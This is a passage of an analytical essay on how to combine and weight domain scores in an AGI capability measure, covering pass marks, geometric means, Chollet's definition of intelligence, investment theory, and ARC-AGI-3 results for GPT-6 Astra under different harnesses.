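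An evaluator could set a lower pass mark and count the domains that reach it. GPT-5 reaches 50% in five of the ten domains and GPT-4 in two. At 80%, the counts are three and one. This method needs no floor, and a pass mark can have a practical justification. For example, a pilot has to pass both an eyesight test and a flying test because flying skill doesn't make up for poor eyesight.

Pass marks have their own drawbacks. If the mark is 50%, a system that improves from 10% to 40% in a domain gets no credit, while one that improves from 49% to 50% gets full credit. A system that is good enough in all ten domains but has an independent 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. A high mark in every domain would also exclude most people, because few are strong in everything.

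A compromise is to add up the scores but require a minimum in each domain. With a minimum of 30%, GPT-5 would score 57% in total but fail in memory storage. A reader would learn how much it can do and what it lacks, without having to choose a value of p.

Evaluators can also publish the profile with no total, as Google DeepMind's framework does. Reynolds warns that a profile can still hide a lot within each domain. If a system improves by 20 points on half the questions and gets worse by 20 points on the other half, its domain score stays the same. In 32 comparisons between ordinary questions and the same questions with irrelevant text added, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but the median size of the change on individual questions was 6.8 points. Even without a total, a company choosing between two systems needs a rule for weighing their strengths against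 their weaknesses, and nobody can check that rule unless it is published.

### When strength makes up for weakness

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another. He cites research showing that limited working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning, and he points to the positive correlations between abilities in CHC theory. The research on working memory is relevant, but the correlations show only that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, not that a failure in one ability disables the rest. Psychologists in the tradition he appeals to calculate an overall IQ by adding up scores on different tests, so strengths can make up for weaknesses there too.

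It is hard to tell from human data which rule is right, because most people's abilities are too even. Someone who scores 60% in five domains and 40% in the other five has an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 49% and a harmonic mean of 48%. All three would predict school grades about equally well. The rules give very different results only when a profile includes some very low scores, which is rare in people but common in AI systems.

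People compensate for their weaknesses. A forgetful person keeps a diary, and an experienced typist with slow reactions can keep up by reading further ahead. AI developers use similar methods, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Developers put an entire codebase into a model's input because the model can't learn the code permanently, or connect the model to a search engine because it can't recall facts reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long inputs require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

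Their objection is convincing for long projects but much weaker for short ones. A model that has a whole contract in its input can answer questions about it without storing anything. For that task, having the text in its input is as good as being able to store it. It would not be good enough for a job in which the worker has to improve with experience.

### How many abilities a task needs

The combining rule can be treated as an assumption about tasks. Suppose each task needs k of the ten domains, every combination of domains is equally common, and a system fails any task that needs a domain it lacks. The system with full marks everywhere except memory storage can then do a share of the tasks equal to

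(10 − k) / 10

| Domains that each task needs | Share of tasks the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of 90% is correct if each task uses one ability, and the minimum of 0% is correct if each task uses all ten. Fourati's score of 38% corresponds to tasks that each need about six abilities, and the geometric mean of 25% to tasks that need seven or eight. If scores below 1% were raised to 1% before averaging, the geometric mean would be 63%, which corresponds to tasks that need fewer than four.

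Many real tasks need only a few domains. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, advanced mathematics takes mathematical ability and reasoning. Translating a letter needs language and some knowledge of the world, but no hearing.

Some jobs use all ten domains. A physics teacher has to know the subject, read essays, do calculations, deal with unexpected questions and keep several pupils' answers in mind. She also has to remember what the class found difficult last week, recall a good example, see who is confused, hear a question from the back and respond before the class loses interest. But she doesn't need full marks in each domain. A teacher who reacts slowly can still teach well, whereas one who forgot every lesson overnight would struggle however much physics she knew. So even in a job that needs every domain, some weaknesses are bottlenecks and others are only inconvenient. With a single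 value of p, a low score counts the same in every domain. Different domain weights would change how much each weakness counts, but wouldn't make any domain optional.

Researchers could find out which rule fits by testing systems on the separate domains and on tasks that combine them. For example, one system might score 100% for reading and 20% for memory, and another 60% for both. If adding is the right rule, the two should do equally well on a task that needs both abilities. If the geometric mean is right, the second should do better, because the combined scores are 45% and 60%. A large set of such comparisons would show how far one ability can substitute for another in machines, and the answer could differ between pairs of abilities.

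## Giving more weight to the ability to learn

If weights are based on benchmark results, memory storage gets no weight as long as every model scores zero on it. There is also an argument for giving it a large weight. If one ability helps to produce the others, an evaluator should count it more heavily than the others, because a system that has it can acquire the abilities it lacks.

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI systems for a job. The first does 90% of the tasks well on its first day and never improves. The second starts at 60%, gains five percentage points a month and reaches 100% after eight months. Over one year the first is slightly better, averaging 90% against 87%, but over two years the second is better, averaging 93%. A test on the first day would put the first system far ahead, and wouldn't show the second one's long-term advantage unless it measured learning.

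### Cattell's investment theory

Cattell, who separated fluid from crystallised intelligence, also had a theory of how the first leads to the second. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* summarises his 1941 version, in which babies are born with fluid ability and build up crystallised intelligence by applying that ability to the world around them. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses the two men's letters to argue that Cattell adopted and renamed two types of intelligence proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb.

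Psychologists call the developed version of this idea investment theory. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) explains that, in this theory, people build up knowledge by applying fluid ability to learning over many years. Time, interest and memory also matter, so two equally able children can end up knowing very different amounts.

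The theory predicts that people who reason well now will gain more knowledge later. A correlation at a single moment can't test this, so researchers have to test the same people at least twice. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, gave vocabulary and reasoning tests to 785 people aged 14 to 24, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They modelled each person's change with an equation of this form:

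change in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning

A second equation swaps the two abilities. Investment theory requires a positive γ in the first equation and a γ of zero in the second. Kievit and colleagues found a positive γ in both, so reasoning predicted gains in vocabulary and vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning. This matches investment theory's prediction for the first equation but not the second, and it supports mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other to grow. However, the study used only one test of each ability, and average scores rose by only about half a point on each.

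Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found no significant link between fluid ability and later gains in knowledge. They also reviewed eight earlier studies that followed young people over time. Fluid ability predicted gains in knowledge in most of the studies that examined the link, but one found the reverse. They judge the evidence for investment theory and its successors largely inconclusive.

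Adults are even harder to study. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* points out that up to adolescence, crystallised intelligence consists mostly of the school curriculum, and afterwards it depends on the work and interests each person chooses. A general knowledge test could therefore miss most of what a nurse or an accountant has learned since school.

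This evidence gives an evaluator only a weak reason to weight reasoning above knowledge, because if each helps the other grow, neither is simply the source of the other. Giving reasoning extra weight might also count it twice, since a person's knowledge score already reflects the reasoning they used to acquire that knowledge.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a stronger case for giving more weight to learning when assessing machines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He calls skill "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence". Developers can get almost any level of skill on a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training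 data, so high skill alone doesn't show that a system could cope with something new.

Chollet defines his terms using the length of computer programs. For each task, he starts from the shortest program that performs it well enough, which he calls the solution.

- Prior knowledge, P, is the share of the solution that the system already has before it practises.
- Experience, E, is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice, as a share of the solution's length. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten examples, the next 90 don't count. If a slow learner needs all 100, they all do.
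- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the share of the solution that is still missing if you combine the system's starting state with the shortest program that fits the practice examples perfectly.

Leaving out some details about probability, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × G / (P + E)]

The next example has two invented systems that reach the same skill on the same task.

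| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | .20 | .40 | .40 | .67 |
| Expert | .90 | .05 | .05 | .05 |

The expert gets less than a tenth of the learner's score because it had little left to learn. Chollet accepts this consequence. The scoring makes more sense for finding out who could learn surgery fastest than for choosing a surgeon.

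Chollet's formula can guide the design of tests, but evaluators can't calculate it because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet doesn't present it as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence consists only of that.

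Chollet also distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces. When developers train a neural network to play a game, he counts the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its output. By analogy, much of the credit for GPT-5's 29 out of 30 points in knowledge, literacy and mathematics belongs to OpenAI's training procedure. GPT-5 also learns on a smaller scale, since it can pick up a new rule from examples in its input.

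*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition based on Chollet's puzzles, describes some entries that used networks with only seven million parameters and no prior training. These networks learned by adjusting their weights for each puzzle, and the report calls their performance competitive. Such a network would get an AGI Score of almost zero, yet it learns a new skill from very little prior knowledge, which is what Chollet wants to reward.

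### Rescoring GPT-5

An evaluator can keep the ten domains and put more weight on those closest to learning. The obvious candidate is memory storage, since a system that can't keep new information can't build on it. GPT-5 scores zero there and averages 63.3% over the other nine domains. If storage has weight w and the other nine share the rest equally, its total is

(1 − w) × 63.3%

This gives 57% at the published weight of 0.1, 51% at 0.2 and 38% at 0.4. Working memory and reasoning also contribute to learning, because a learner has to hold new information in mind and work out what follows from it.

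| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each domain | 27% | 57% |
| Reasoning 40%, the rest shared equally | 18% | 61% |
| Working memory 40%, the rest shared equally | 25% | 51% |
| Memory storage 40%, the rest shared equally | 18% | 38% |
| Reasoning, working memory and storage doubled | 22% | 52% |
| Only those three domains | 7% | 37% |

"The ability to learn" is therefore too vague to determine a weighting. Cattell's theory is mainly about fluid reasoning, and giving that domain 40% of the weight raises GPT-5's total by four points, while giving storage 40% lowers it by 19 points. GPT-4's total is 18% under either weighting.

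Hendrycks and colleagues considered giving reasoning a special role and decided against it. Tests of fluid reasoning strongly predict how well people do on other cognitive tests, but the researchers note that this may not hold for AI systems. That is a good reason not to base the weights on a human correlation, but it doesn't address the argument for giving storage more weight, which rests on what a system can do after gaining new experience.

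Giving more weight to learning also changes how much future progress counts. If a successor to GPT-5 got half marks for storage and otherwise stayed the same, its total would rise by 5 points under equal weights and by 20 if storage counted for 40%.

### Long contexts, search and notebooks

A deployed model can draw on new information in several ways. Its developer can train it further and release a new version. The model can use its current input (its context). The software around it can also save notes and load them into a later session. The AGI Score gives storage points only for what a system recalls in a new session without external tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists how to treat memory as one of the choices left to whoever applies a psychometric definition, so another evaluator could use a different rule.

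Hendrycks and colleagues class long contexts and search engines as "capability contortions" rather than memory. In their view, search hides two problems. A model can't reliably access the knowledge it already has, and it has no lasting record of its own experiences that it can update. Fetching documents helps with the first problem but is a poor substitute for the missing record, because remembering how a project went wrong involves more than finding a file about it.

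The obvious reply is that people use tools too. A doctor who checks a patient's notes before an appointment isn't pretending to have a memory. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook, and argued that the notebook serves as his memory because he always carries it, consults it readily and trusts what it contains.

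By that standard, saved notes could count as a model's memory if they are available in every session and the model uses them without a reminder. Notes work well for facts such as a client's address or preferred punctuation, but less well for skills such as negotiation, where reading your own notes helps but isn't enough to make you good. An evaluator could settle much of the question of whether notes are enough by testing whether the system does a task better after a month of practice, however it stores what it learned. If the system can use notes, people in the comparison group should have notebooks too, which would make tests of word-for-word recall very easy for them.

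Changing the model's own weights would be closer to human learning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that continually adjusts the weights to take in new experiences. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of GPT-5's other gaps, but think lasting memory needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

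Those forecasts depend on the weights. With equal weights, a system can score 95% overall with only 50% on storage. If storage counted for 40% of the total, the system would need at least 87.5% on storage to reach the same overall score.

*Continual Learning*, an essay from November 2025, is more pessimistic and claims there has been no measurable progress on storage. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, but that is weak evidence because near misses get no credit. GPT-5 could have been somewhat better than GPT-4 at retaining information and still fallen short of the pass marks.

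### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a task, because a system has to discover each game's goal and rules by acting. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. The number of actions is a rough measure of Chollet's experience term, since every action gives the player new information.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing their earlier parts.

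| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two headline scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness, although the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

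OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize found a similar pattern in its own tests of Astra. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so the higher scores are closer to the performance customers get.

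These results are good evidence that Astra can learn within a task. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The results also support giving memory more weight, since the same model did far better when it could keep track of its own thinking. Neither organisation's overall figures separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of the summaries.

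A low action count shows that Astra needed little new experience, but it doesn't measure how much Astra already knew. Although the games require only basic concepts such as objects, small numbers and goals, Astra may have learned a lot in training about how games usually work. Many of the roughly 500 people in the comparison had presumably played video games too.

The results also leave open whether a model retains what it learns after a session ends. Keeping hidden reasoning and summaries helps it remember earlier moves in a game it is still playing. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester describes Astra's self-learning as being here "for one session". To test for longer retention, an evaluator could let Astra master a game, give it a week of other work, and then start a new session with new levels that follow the same rules. If Astra needed as many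 actions as before, it would have kept nothing useful. Chollet's basic formula doesn't measure lasting memory either, because it resets the learner before each new task, although he says it could be extended to lifelong learning.

ARC-AGI-3 counts for little in the AGI Score because Hendrycks and colleagues relate it to the test of adaptation, which is worth one point. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 matters much more under that definition.

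### How much a knowledgeable system needs to learn

The main objection to weighting learning heavily is that a system that starts with nearly complete knowledge has less to learn. A new employee may spend months learning tax law or a programming language that a model can use from the start. Comparing only how fast the two learn would ignore that head start. Chollet would reply that built-in knowledge doesn't help in situations the developers never anticipated. That is true, but many jobs involve few such situations.

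One way to set the weight of storage is by the share q of a system's tasks that depend on something it must have learned and kept since its release. If GPT-5 fails all of those tasks and does as well on the rest as its average over the other nine domains, its success rate is (1 − q) × 63.3%, which is the earlier formula with q in place of w. A weight of 10% therefore suits work in which one task in ten requires lasting memory. The share may be close to zero for translating nineteenth-century novels, but it could well exceed 40% for an assistant who works with the same team for years.

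The share also depends on how fast the relevant facts change and how often the developer releases a new model. If 5% of the facts in a field go out of date each month, 14% are out of date after three months and 46% after a year. Retraining a model every quarter can therefore make up for much of its inability to learn by itself. This works for public facts such as new laws and prices, but not for a company's private decisions or a customer's dislike of phone calls, which somebody has to put in the model's context every time.

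The company choosing between two systems faces the same question. If the company's work changes so fast that the first system loses two percentage points a month, that system averages 78% over the first year instead of 90%. The second system, if it keeps up with the changes, still averages 87% and is the better choice from the first year.
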